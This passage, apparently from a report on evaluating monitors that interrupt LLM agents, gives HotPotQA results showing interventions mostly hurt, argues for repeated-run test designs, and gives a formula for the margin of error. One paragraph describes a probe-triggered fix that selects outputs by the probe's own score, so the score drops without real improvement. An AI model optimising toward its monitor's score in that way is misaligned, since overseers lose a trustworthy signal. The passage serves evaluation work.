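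A better monitor wouldn't have helped much. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in attempts that would have failed would gain just 4.0 to 7.7 points. Qwen completed 57% of tasks with no intervention, 51% with the monitor, and 49% with interventions at random steps at the same rate as the monitor. Most of the damage came from interrupting the agent at all. Nearly all the spoiled attempts involved an intervention at one of the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

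Some of the apparent rescues and losses may be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Always picking the better of two finished Qwen runs would raise the success rate from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs with the same success rate, the second would succeed on about 26% of the tasks the first failed and fail on about 19% of the tasks the first completed, without any intervention. This variation doesn't bias the overall change in success rate, but it inflates both u and d.

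A team should run each prompt at least four times: twice without intervention, once with the monitor and once with interventions at random steps. The two runs without intervention show how much results vary by chance and what the system could gain by using its extra computation for a second attempt. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two finished attempts gained 6.7 to 11 points, and for every agent this was more than perfect intervention gained.

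The comparison has to use final answers checked independently of the monitor. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a test in which a probe's alarm triggers one of three responses: telling the model to recheck, regenerating the previous reasoning step, or generating several alternatives for the current step. The third response keeps the alternative with the lowest error score from the same probe, so the score will nearly always fall, whether or not the reasoning has improved.

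The number of prompts determines how small an effect the test can detect. If c is the share of prompts on which the intervention turns a wrong answer into a right one, b the share on which it does the opposite, and N the number of prompts, the 95% margin on the net gain is about

1.96 × √((b + c − (c − b)²) / N)

If the intervention changes the outcome on 10% of prompts and produces a net gain of three percentage points, a test with about 420 prompts has a margin of error of three points, as large as the gain itself. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. If 20% of outcomes change, a single run of 50 tasks has a margin of about 12 points. A run of that size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but can't confirm a gain of three points.
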